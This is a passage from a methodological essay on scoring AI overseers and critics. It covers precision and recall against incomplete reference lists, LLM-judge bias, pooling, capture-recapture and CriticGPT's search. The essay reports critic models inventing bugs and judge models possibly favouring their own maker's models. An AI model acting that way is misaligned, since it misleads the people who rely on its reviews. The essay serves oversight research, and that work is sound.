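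The rates are uncertain. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the judge recognised 39 of 44 real matches and made no false ones, so an observed recall of 60% would imply a true recall of 68%. But with only 44 real matches, *s* could reasonably be between about 0.79 and 0.98, which puts the true recall between 61% and 76%.

Labeling a separate sample for each protocol is safer. Suppose the trial covers 40 analyses with five listed defects each, 200 in total. The matcher credits protocol A with finding 110 of them and protocol B with finding 140. For each protocol, people then check 50 of the credited defects and 50 of the uncredited ones.

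| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed recall | 55% | 70% |
| Credited defects really found | 48 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Uncredited defects really found | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Corrected recall | 57% | 62% |

B's corrected recall is 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.62, and A's is calculated the same way. The correction cuts B's lead by two thirds, to five points. The labeling sample alone gives that lead a standard error of about four points, so the evaluator would need to label more cases before ranking the protocols on recall.

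The people who label the sample should not know which protocol produced a critique or what the matcher decided. They also need to see defects the matcher left unmatched, because if they check only accepted matches, they will find the false ones but won't learn how many real matches it rejected.

An evaluator can get a rough figure for *f* with less work. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* pairs each review with a known error from a different item, so any match must be false. The matcher accepted 0 of 298 such pairs on one dataset and 3 of 300 on another. An evaluator could run this test separately on short and long critiques to see how much length matters. The test probably underestimates *f*, because an error from another text is easier to rule out than a different problem with the same merge.

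### A judge from the overseer's model family

A judge may recognise findings more readily when a related model wrote them, for instance because the two share wording or assumptions. Then *s* or *f* in the formula would differ between overseers, and the measured ranking could be wrong even if the judge performed well on average. The reference entry gives some protection, since the judge only has to compare a finding with a stated defect, but a related model may have written the entry too. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the bug descriptions for Pereira and colleagues, who acknowledge that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may favour comments phrased like those descriptions.

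Their three sets of scores allow a rough test of whether GPT-5.4 favours reviewers from OpenAI, its maker. The table gives recall for reviews without self-revision.

| Reviewer | Company | GPT-5.4 as judge | Mean of the other two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 31.0% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 25.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 14.9% | 13.5% |

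GPT-5.4 scored two OpenAI models higher than the other judges did, but it also scored Google's Gemma higher and the third OpenAI model lower. It may simply score strong reviewers more leniently. The comparison shows no clear sign that GPT-5.4 favours OpenAI models, but it includes so few reviewers that a bias of two or three points could easily go undetected.

Xi and colleagues avoided the most direct form of the problem, a model judging its own answers, perhaps without intending to. Their judge was always the model that had planted the error, so leaving models' scores on their own planted errors out of the ranking removed every such case.

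Kumar and colleagues note that Claude Opus judged both Anthropic's models and other companies' models, and that its quality scores may favour the style of Anthropic's. They repeated part of the comparison on an outside benchmark with a different judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 again beat Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because both are Anthropic models, this result supports Haiku's lead over Sonnet but cannot show whether the original judge favoured Anthropic over its competitors. Testing for that bias would require hand-labeled findings from each company's models, with *s* and *f* estimated separately for each.

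## True flaws that the reference list does not contain

In the invented trial, six of protocol B's ten findings and one of protocol A's four match nothing on the list. Suppose a statistician who did not help write the list checks all seven unmatched findings.

| Unmatched finding | How the statistician checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B: the analysis tests 12 outcomes without allowing for the number of tests | counts the tests in the script | true |
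| B: the table gives doses in grams instead of milligrams | looks at the trial plan | true |
| B: the script sets no random seed, so its error margins change slightly between runs | runs it twice | true |
| B: the table mixes one and two decimal places | reads the table | true |
| B: the treatment and control labels are swapped | compares them with the enrolment records | false |
| B: the script includes patients who withdrew before treatment | looks at the same records | false |
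| A: the text gives the wrong length for the trial | looks at the trial plan | false |

Four of B's apparent false positives are valid flaws that the reference list omits. Their effect on the comparison depends on how the evaluator treats unmatched findings.

### Four policies

An evaluator can count unmatched findings as errors, ignore them, check them and correct only the precision score, or check them and also add the true ones to the reference list.

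| Policy | Precision of A | Precision of B | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Ignore | not measured | not measured | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Check, correct precision only | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Check, extend the list | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Counting unmatched findings as errors takes no extra work and is reasonable when the reference list is nearly complete. When the list is less complete and the instructions asked for every flaw, this policy penalises overseers for following the instructions. Ignoring unmatched findings avoids that problem, but it lets overseers add any number of false claims without lowering their scores. Evaluators who ignore unmatched findings should at least report how many findings each critique contained.

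If only precision is corrected, recall is still measured against a list that neither protocol helped to write. Extending the list to nine defects shows more of what A missed, but B's recall of 0.89 is then inflated, because four of the nine are on the list only because B reported them.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which measures how many security flaws AI agents find in JavaScript code, is an extreme case of this. Its reference list consists of the findings of Snyk's own scanner, so the scanner has 100% recall for every type of flaw.

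Extending the list is clearly right when the list was wrong. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which auditors looked for defects injected into the records of AI trading agents. One altered record can break several rules, and in part of the test the old answer key listed only one of two defects. Auditors who reported the other defect lost precision for a correct finding. Rescoring the stored responses with a corrected key removed the penalty, which is a good reason to keep the full text of every critique.

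B's adjudicated precision of 0.80 is too high because the usual procedure checks only the unmatched findings and assumes the matched ones are true. B's match on R2 is the claim that the merge loses patients, but it loses none. If the statistician had checked all ten of B's findings, only seven would have counted as true, and B's precision would have been 0.70, below A's 0.75. An evaluator who uses a loose match criterion should check the matched findings too.

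### How often an apparent false alarm is real

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) took 300 questions with source passages and altered one claim in the passages for each question. Three models answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then checked the answers against the original passages. If an answer had not adopted the altered claim, the automatic scoring counted any error reported in it as a false positive.

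A human reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the model had correctly reported some other error. For example, one answer avoided the altered claim but attributed a lease accounting rule to the SEC, the US securities regulator, while the source attributed it to FASB, which sets accounting standards. Of the other three cases, two came from mistakes in labeling whether the answer had adopted the claim and one was unclear, so none was confirmed as a real false positive.

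I wouldn't be a fair reading to conclude that nearly all false alarms are real.

The reviewer worked alone and chose cases by type, not at random. Even in a random sample, 25 cases with no false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. Of the 209 apparent false positives, 176 concerned responses that refused to answer or reported conflicting evidence. Such a response may be sensible given the altered passages but wrong given the original ones, so the alteration probably created many of the extra errors.

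*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. The system has five AI critics look for limitations that a scientific paper does not admit, and its reference list comes from peer reviews and from later papers that cite the work. The system's developers classified 100 outputs that matched nothing on the list:

| Type of unmatched output | Share |
|---|---|
| Real, but more specific than the list entry | 40% |
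| Plausible, but nobody had recorded it | 27% |
| Already admitted in the paper | 20% |
| Incorrect | 13% |

The system's list precision was 40.3%. If the 100 outputs are typical, counting the plausible unrecorded ones as correct raises precision to about 56%, and counting the over-specific ones as well raises it to about 80%. These figures are rough, partly because the developers judged their own system, which they acknowledge could bias the results, particularly for the 27% judged plausible but unrecorded.

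The over-specific outputs are a matching problem. If the list entry is "insufficient ablation study" (too few tests of what each component contributes) and the system names one missing test, a looser criterion would count a match. That might raise recall as well as precision, whereas counting an unrecorded flaw as correct can raise only precision unless the evaluator adds it to the list.

The list may also omit many flaws of particular kinds. Fairness concerns made up 18.5% of the system's outputs but only 0.9% of the list. The developers suspect that reviewers rarely raise such concerns, though the system may also raise too many. Either way, an overseer who looks for kinds of flaws that the list's makers didn't look for will have low list precision.

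List precision can still rank systems correctly even when it is much too low for all of them. Two people and two models also rated the validity of a sample of outputs from each of the seven systems and variants in the study, on a scale of 1 to 5. The people did not know which system had written each output. The validity ratings put the seven in the same order as list precision does, except that two neighbours swap places.

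Contractors confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT flagged, compared with 6% on a second rating without critiques. In the other 76% of the flagged answers, the complaint was minor, wrong or too hard for them to verify.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that the released checking code for one benchmark never ran the tests, so the benchmark's "correct" labels were unreliable. Measured against adjudicated labels, AI reviewers still rejected 3.7% of correct programs, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the code.

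These rates vary too much to reuse one in a new test. They depend on how complete the list is, how strong the overseer is and what counts as valid, so each evaluator has to check some of the unmatched findings.

### Separating unlisted from false

Some benchmarks build this distinction into the scoring. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar has a judge model give each comment on a code change one of three labels:

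- confirmed: it raises the same underlying issue as a human reviewer's comment, in the same area, and calls for the same type of change
- plausible: it is a correct observation about the visible code, but no human reviewer made it
- fabricated: it refers to code that isn't there or makes a false claim

With these labels, and with R2 counted as a match, A has three confirmed comments and one fabricated comment, while B has four confirmed, four plausible and two fabricated. The hallucination rate, which is the share of comments that are fabricated, is 25% for A and 20% for B, although A's list precision is almost twice B's.

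"Plausible" is a weaker label than "unlisted valid flaw" because it can also cover correct observations that don't identify a defect, such as the remark that a function has two callers. An overseer could fill a critique with such remarks. Kumar limits this with a small penalty when more than 70% of the comments are plausible, and the overall score also includes a term for the share of confirmed comments.

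Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, separate the two questions more completely. Their method, MetaCritique, splits a critique into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense alone. "The script drops rows with missing outcomes, which biases the average" contains two. The two ratios then use different standards:

- precision = units of the critique that are factually correct ÷ all its units
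- recall = units of a reference critique that the critique covers ÷ all units of the reference critique

A model judges precision by comparing each unit of the critique with the question, the answer under review and a reference answer. This comparison does not use the reference critique, so reporting a true flaw that the reference critique omits does not lower precision. Recall does depend on the reference critique, which GPT-4 wrote, so reporting a true flaw that GPT-4 missed does not raise recall.

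GPT-4 also judged the units, and was 88% to 89% accurate on precision and 85% to 87% on recall. A person doing the same tasks scored 86% to 90% on precision and 85% to 86% on recall. These figures come from question answering, reasoning and summaries, where a reference answer is easy to write, so they are weak evidence of how accurate either would be on a long analysis with no agreed correct version.

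Checking units against the facts also rewards true statements that aren't criticisms. A critique that correctly summarises the trial in five units and then makes one false complaint has a precision of 5/6. Evaluators who use the method to score oversight should drop units that don't claim a flaw.

### Bounds and samples

Without checking anything, an evaluator can still give limits for adjudicated precision, provided the matches are correct:

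matched ÷ all findings ≤ precision ≤ (matched + unchecked unmatched) ÷ all findings

Before the evaluator checks any unmatched findings, the upper limit on precision is always 1. B's precision is between 0.40 and 1.00 and A's is between 0.75 and 1.00, so the evaluator can't rank them. Each check either raises the lower limit or reduces the upper one. Once A's unmatched finding proves false, A's precision is exactly 0.75, and B can beat it only if at least four of B's six unmatched findings prove true. The evaluator could stop as soon as three of those six had proved false.

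For a larger test, a random sample is enough. Suppose a protocol produces 100 findings, of which 40 match the list. The evaluator checks 30 of the 60 unmatched ones, and 12 are true. That is 40%, which suggests 24 true findings among the 60:

precision ≈ (40 + 24) ÷ 100 = 0.64

The 95% margin is about 0.08 either way. The sample also gives limits that involve no estimation. Because 52 findings are now known to be true and 18 false, precision must be between 0.52 and 0.82.

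The sample has to be random, and each protocol needs its own sample. If the evaluator checks only the findings that look promising, the estimated share of true findings will be too high. A sample can't show directly how many distinct flaws the list lacks, because several of the 24 findings may describe the same flaw. To extend the list, somebody has to check every unmatched finding and merge the repeats.

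### Pooling

Information retrieval has dealt with incomplete lists for decades, because nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one. TREC, a series of retrieval tests run by NIST, therefore introduced *pooling*, which *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) describes. The organisers take the top-ranked documents from many search systems, have people judge them, and treat every other document as irrelevant.

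An evaluator can do the same with critiques by collecting the findings of every protocol, merging duplicates, having someone check each distinct finding, and using the true ones as the reference list. The nine defects in the invented trial are those on the original list plus the true findings pooled from two critiques.

The quality of a pool depends on the variety of systems that contribute to it and the number of documents judged from each. In the 1999 TREC-8 collection, searches that involved people contributed most of the relevant documents that no other search had found, and their scores fell the most when those documents were removed from the pool. Similarly, in a pool made up mostly of AI critiques, a person reviewing alone could find flaws that no other critique found and score lower if those flaws were left out.

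Even a single model can produce more varied critiques when run under different protocols. In one comparison in *Tree-of-Concerns*, three protocols using the same model matched 40 list entries combined, while the best single protocol matched 22.

A protocol evaluated after the pool has closed is most at risk. Suppose protocol C reports two real flaws that neither A nor B found. Both count as errors because they are not on the list of nine.

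*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured how much missing relevance judgments change the ranking of search systems. For each of six families of search model, the experimenters removed the documents that only that family had found, treated them as irrelevant, and counted how many pairs of systems swapped places in the ranking. There were 10 swaps on one dataset, 8 on another, 1 on a third, and none on a fourth, where the families' results overlapped more. Judging the new documents each time a system was added eliminated all 19 swaps.

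Evaluators can run the same test on critiques by removing the flaws that only one protocol found and scoring again. Without the four flaws that B contributed, recall returns to 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, and B's lead shrinks from 56 points to 20.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody reported

Pooling can't reveal a flaw that every overseer missed. Two older methods estimate how many there are.

In *error seeding*, the evaluator plants defects in an output that also has natural ones. Suppose an overseer finds 15 of 20 planted defects and 9 natural ones. If natural defects are equally easy to find, the 9 are also about 75% of the total:

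9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 natural defects, so about 3 remain

Twenty planted defects are too few to estimate recall precisely. The 95% range is roughly 53% to 89%, which implies 10 to 17 natural defects. The estimate can be wrong even with thousands of planted defects, because they can be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If the overseer's recall on natural defects were 50%, there would be 18 natural defects.

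*Capture-recapture* needs no planted defects. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its introduction to software inspection to 1992. If two overseers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ true defects and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

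*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose two overseers find 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common. The second overseer found half of the first one's defects, so its recall is probably about half, and its 10 defects suggest a total of 20. Together they found 16, which would leave 4 that neither found.

For the invented trial, the formula gives 3 × 8 ÷ 2 = 12 defects, three more than A and B found between them. But if B's finding on R2 doesn't match, B has seven true findings and shares only one with A, so the estimate rises to 21. The Chapman version of the formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1, varies less when counts are small and gives 11 and 15 in these two cases. Neither version is very useful with so little overlap.

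False findings also inflate the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number of flaws divided by the other list's precision. Using all ten of B's findings instead of the eight true ones would raise the estimate for the trial from 12 to 15. Somebody therefore has to check the findings before applying the formula.

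### When overseers share blind spots

The capture-recapture formula assumes that the two overseers find defects independently, so one overseer finding a defect doesn't make the other more likely to find it. AI reviewers that share blind spots violate this assumption. They find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total too low.

Suppose an analysis has 20 defects, 10 easy and 10 hard. Each of two reviewers finds an easy defect with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. On average, each finds 10 defects, 8.2 of which the other also finds. The formula estimates the total as 10 × 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 12 defects. Together the reviewers find about 12, so they appear to have found nearly everything when they have missed about eight.

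Song's two AI reviews, whose overlap implies about 102 planted errors where there were 150, show a similar shortfall.

Human inspectors have the same problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They propose a correction based on experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends a model in which some defects are easier to find than others. This model helps with differences in difficulty, but no model can use the overlap between overseers' findings to count defects that no overseer can find.

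Chang and Zhang (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Screening* that the formula still gives a minimum for the number of missed items if the overseers' successes are positively related. In their invented example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. If we ignore the overlap between the reviewers' nominations, their recall could be anywhere from 13% to 100%, because we don't know how many of the other 800 papers are acceptable.

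The overlap between reviewers narrows this estimate. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. All three reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so recall is at most 44%.

The formula's result is no longer a minimum if the overseers specialise. If one reads only the script and the other reads only the text, they will share few defects even if each finds nearly all the defects in their part, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. Chang and Zhang suggest applying the formula separately within each specialism.

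The only way to avoid assumptions about the overseers is to check what nobody flagged. In the same example, experts would need to read 192 of the 800 rejected papers to estimate the missed share to within five percentage points of the whole collection. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't increase that number.

Unreported flaws are harder to sample than papers because no list contains them. An evaluator can sample parts of the output instead. Suppose the trial analysis has 20 steps and the overseers flagged eight. A statistician examines six of the other 12, chosen at random, and finds a flaw in one. That suggests about two flawed steps among the 12, although a sample of six is very weak evidence. The estimate also relies on the statistician noticing any flaw in the sampled steps.

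### Who can check a flaw that the list's makers missed

Checking a flaw is often much easier than finding it. The statistician needed only minutes to check most of B's findings, because each involved something specific to look up, count or run. The list's makers could have confirmed these flaws too, but they had not thought to look for them.

Findings are difficult to judge when the checker couldn't have made them and can't easily test them, such as a claim about how a rarely used software library behaves. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to check a critique's obscure claims. A true finding of this kind may be the most valuable in a critique and also the most likely to be marked false.

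A checker can also accept a confident explanation that is wrong. The contractors who confirmed 24% of CriticGPT's complaints could see its critique, which may have persuaded some of them. The comparison with the 6% can't separate persuasion from real help.

Such errors change the estimated precision. In the sampling example, suppose the checkers accept 90% of true findings but also 20% of false ones. They accepted 40% of the sample, so the share of true findings is (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 29%, and precision is 0.57 instead of 0.64. An evaluator can measure both acceptance rates by adding findings already known to be true or false, including some convincing false ones.

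For code, a test can sometimes replace the expert. If a reviewer claims that a program fails on an empty file, anyone can check by running it on one. In Farrag's study, when reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program and had to propose a fix, the fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews. Passing is good evidence that the reviewer understood the bug, if the tests cover it. Tests can also expose false complaints, since some of the edits that reviewers proposed for correct programs introduced failures.

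When there is no code to run, a trusted reference answer helps in checking whether a reported flaw is real. In Sun and colleagues' precision task, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about three points on human critiques and six on model critiques when it had no reference answer. But whoever wrote the reference answer may have missed the same flaw.

Chang and Zhang show why agreement among several AI models isn't enough to establish that a claim is true. If the models judge the claim using the same mistaken assumptions, they will agree whether it is true or false, and adding more models doesn't help. Their votes need to be compared with some outside judgements, but Khan and colleagues found that most code-review benchmarks with model judges don't report how well the judges agree with human experts.

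Where possible, the checker should be someone who didn't write the list or build any of the protocols, and who doesn't know which protocol a finding came from. Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the misleading summaries judge new critiques of them, which is reasonable for short texts that the writers know well. For a long AI analysis, there may be no one who knows the material that well.

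The checker should also be able to leave a finding undecided. If the statistician couldn't settle one of the four true findings, B's adjudicated precision would be between 0.70 and 0.80. That range includes A's 0.75, so the evaluator should not rank A and B on precision.

### Where nitpicks belong

Truth isn't the only thing to check. Two of B's four new findings, the missing random seed and the mixed decimal places, are arguably nitpicks. Nobody would read the trial's results differently because of them. B's adjudicated precision depends on how the evaluator treats them:

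| Treatment of the two nitpicks | Precision of B |
|---|---|
| Count as true findings | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Leave out of the count | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Count as errors | 6/10 = 0.60 |

B is ahead of A, level with it or behind it, although nobody disputes a single fact.

McAleese and colleagues report nitpicks and invented bugs as one combined rate, which is much higher for models than for people. This rate is a fair measure of how much of a critique a reader could do without, but it can't distinguish a critic that mostly nitpicks from one that mostly invents bugs. The difference matters because a reader can dismiss a nitpick in a few seconds, while an invented bug may take an hour to disprove or lead someone to break working code.

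It is better to count nitpicks separately and publish three numbers for each protocol: true findings worth reporting, nitpicks, and false findings. If B's R2 finding still counts as a match, B has six, two and two, and A has three, zero and one. Readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their use.

But nitpicks should stay off the extended list. Without B's two nitpicks, the list has seven flaws, and recall is 0.43 for A and 0.86 for B. If the evaluator accepted every true remark, an overseer could add 20 complaints about formatting to the list of nine and cut A's recall to 3/29, or 0.10, without finding anything important.

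The threshold for what is worth reporting should therefore be written down before anyone sees the critiques, and the original entries should have to meet it too. R4, the unsafe file path, might not meet it if the script will run only once, on the statistician's own computer.

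## Why one overseer can have many pairs of precision and recall

Overseers also set their own threshold for which suspicions are strong enough to write down. Protocol B's critique has ten findings and protocol A's has four, so part of the difference in their scores may come from different thresholds. If B's overseer had ranked the ten findings from most to least certain, the evaluator could have scored only the top of the ranking.

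| Findings scored | Matches | List precision | Recall | False findings, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| First 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1 |
| All 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2 |

With a limit of four findings, B has the same precision and recall as A. With a limit of six, B's recall stays at 0.80 and its precision rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

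Each row is an *operating point*, the pair of precision and recall that an overseer reaches at one setting. *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) describes how radiologists move to a higher operating point when they read images more aggressively. A *precision-recall curve* joins all of one overseer's operating points. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that when a program attaches a confidence score to each detection, evaluators draw the curve by calculating precision and recall at every score threshold. Evaluators can do the same for a person who ranks or rates their own findings.

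Adding findings to a critique can't lower its recall. It can raise or lower its precision, but precision usually falls if overseers list their surest findings first.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of operating points for which no other point is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. In the table, the limits of two, four and six findings are on the frontier. Scoring all ten findings is not, because six findings give the same recall with higher precision. A change of protocol can move an overseer along the frontier or push the frontier outward, and only an outward shift is a gain in skill. If one protocol leads on precision and the other on recall, one precision-recall pair for each isn't enough to tell which change occurred.

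Cutting a ranked critique off at different lengths is an easy way to get more pairs of precision and recall, but an overseer who knows about the limit in advance may search differently. Varying the instructions is a more realistic test. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the instructions also moves an AI code reviewer along its precision-recall frontier.

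Combining overseers also changes the operating point. In Litvak's test, all the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. The combined critiques must also contain at least as many distinct false complaints as any one system's critiques, but without a count of those complaints, the effect on precision is unknown.

### How CriticGPT's search changes the setting

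McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. The team therefore built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets the user choose the balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones without retraining the critic.

A CriticGPT critique consists of *highlights*, which are passages quoted from the answer under review, each followed by a comment. The search also uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict how contractors would rank critiques for overall quality. It works as follows:

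1. Start the critique with the characters that open a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from both, along with any last paragraph that has no highlight. Open another quotation in each and sample four continuations of each.
4. Score the eight new critiques, keep the best two, and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds.
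5. From the critiques of all four rounds, choose the one with the highest value of reward score + length bonus × number of highlights.

The first round produces four critiques and each of the three later rounds produces eight, so the final choice is among 28. Forcing a new quotation makes the critic continue where it might have stopped, but the shorter critiques from early rounds can still be chosen.

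Suppose three of the 28 critiques have the following invented scores.

| Highlights | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Bonus of 0.15 | Bonus of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.30 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **1.40** | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.25 | **2.3** |

A larger bonus selects a longer critique from the same set, even though the reward model scores it lower. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus values, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four and five highlights. In most of their results, "CriticGPT" means the version that averages four.

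On the Human Detected Bugs, the settings formed a frontier, with longer critiques being more comprehensive but also containing more nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one, which they considered too expensive.

The critic trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the search, was much more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. Neither model was ahead on both precision and recall, so we can't tell from these two points which is the better critic. The comparison with a less-trained version of ChatGPT is clearer because the critic had both higher precision and higher recall on these bugs.

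When the team applied the search to ChatGPT with the same reward model, ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. CriticGPT could therefore reach a part of the frontier that ChatGPT couldn't, which is a stronger result than a lead at any one setting.

### Ratings in place of counts

McAleese and colleagues compare this trade-off to precision and recall, but their frontier uses ratings. Contractors rated comprehensiveness from 1 to 7, based on whether a critique had missed any clear and severe problem. They saw a description of the originally detected bug, but they couldn't mark a critique down for missing a defect they didn't know about. The rating is therefore most reliable for the described bug and less reliable for other defects.

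The questions about false claims are also coarser than precision. Contractors rated whether a critique contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one invented problem. Suppose every finding has a 10% chance of being invented. A critique with two findings then has a 19% chance of containing an invented problem, and one with five has a 41% chance, although precision is 90% for both. The rated frontier could therefore slope even if longer critiques were no less precise. Counting the findings in each critique would separate this effect from a real loss of precision.

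### When a person edits the critic's draft

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented problems. This placed the human-critic teams beyond the frontier of the models working alone. People working without help wrote the fewest nitpicks and invented problems, but their critiques were much less comprehensive.

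The teams had no such advantage in the raters' overall preferences. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons with those of unaided people, and the teams' critiques in 60.4% of such comparisons. Whether the team is worth using therefore depends on how much harm a false finding does.

Editing can improve both precision and recall, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the person deletes a share *a* of the draft's false findings and a share *b* of its true ones, then adds some defects the draft missed.

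- Deleting raises precision if *a* is greater than *b*.
- Recall does not fall if the person adds at least as many defects as they wrongly delete.

If an output has ten defects and a draft critique has six true findings and four false ones, precision and recall are both 0.60. Suppose the person deletes three of the false findings and one true one, then adds one defect the draft missed. The critique now has six true findings and one false one, so precision rises to 0.86 and recall stays at 0.60. If the person also added a second missed defect, recall would be 0.70.

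Going beyond the critic's frontier takes more than removing false findings, because setting the search to produce shorter critiques does that too. The person has to separate true findings from false ones better than the reward model does. Contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals, while the search relied on a score. This probably explains why they went beyond the frontier, though McAleese and colleagues didn't test it. The contractors often deleted comments and added them less often, which fits a gain mainly in precision.

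*MQM Re-Annotation* gives some evidence about *a* and *b*. Google researchers had professional translators edit lists of errors in translations. The researchers had planted false errors in some lists by marking one or two random words as a major mistake. The translators deleted 82% of the planted errors in Chinese–English translations and 71% in English–German ones. They deleted only 25% and 21% of the errors listed by another translator, some of which were presumably wrong. So *a* was well above *b*. But random words are easier to reject than a critic's plausible invention. Translators also varied, and one kept 79% of the planted errors.

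When the translators edited lists from automatic systems, they mainly marked additional errors. They added between 1.7 and 2.0 times as many as the list contained, and when they worked from scratch they marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems. CriticGPT's contractors, by contrast, made fewer comments than the model when they worked alone. A person's editing probably raises recall most when the draft list is short and precision most when it is long.

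### When the draft replaces the search

Editing a draft can also add findings without changing recall. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs with planted quality issues. They assigned each developer one program to review from scratch and another that came with a review by GPT-4, a much weaker model than current ones.

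| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Issues kept from the draft, mean | – | 7.1 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers barely added to them. Excluding the issues they kept from GPT-4, the developers listed about 4.7 of their own per review, compared with 7.7 when they worked from scratch. They mostly commented on the lines that GPT-4 had marked. With an average of four planted issues per program, list precision fell from roughly 26% to 17%. The extra issues weren't necessarily false, but two other developers rated those suggested by GPT-4 as less severe than the planted ones.

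For a third program, the experimenters gave the developers a draft, presented as AI-written, that named every planted issue. The developers usually reported all of these issues, so the team's recall depended heavily on the draft's recall. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, so that the person still searches the whole program.

The editor's attitude to AI matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who distrusted AI corrected AI-generated entries more often, and more of their corrections were unnecessary. People with a favourable view of AI left more errors in place. Two equally skilled editors could therefore reach different precision and recall with the same draft.

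### A team study with both measures

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports precision and recall for each legal requirement. In this study, a defect is a requirement that a court case does not meet. The reviewers were 66 law students, and each group made 204 decisions per requirement.

| Requirement | Defects in 204 decisions | Precision, alone → with AI | Recall, alone → with AI |
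|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 32 | 0.41 → 0.57 | 0.91 → 0.97 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.61 → 0.94 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.79 → 0.86 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

The assisted students had higher precision and recall on three of the five requirements, so they didn't simply become more or less willing to reject a case. The gains in precision are more convincing than those in recall, because the researchers warn that the apparent changes in recall on the first three requirements come from only one or two cases.

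For the assistant alone, the study reports only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the teams went beyond the assistant's own frontier. The teams were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Precision falls when defects are rare

Precision in the court study was lowest for ownership records, mainly because they had the fewest defects. The unaided students wrongly rejected about 22 sound ownership records and 42 sound payment dates, yet their precision was 0.12 on ownership and 0.41 on payment dates. They also missed a larger share of the ownership defects, which lowered precision further. If ownership defects had been as common as payment defects and the students had made errors at the same rates, their precision on ownership would have been about 0.46.

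For critiques, let *r* be recall, *d* the average number of defects per output and *f* the average number of false findings per output. If the overseer reports each defect at most once, then

precision = *r* × *d* ÷ (*r* × *d* + *f*)

The table applies this to an overseer with a recall of 0.8 who makes one false finding per output.

| Defects per output | True findings per output | Precision | F1 |
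|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
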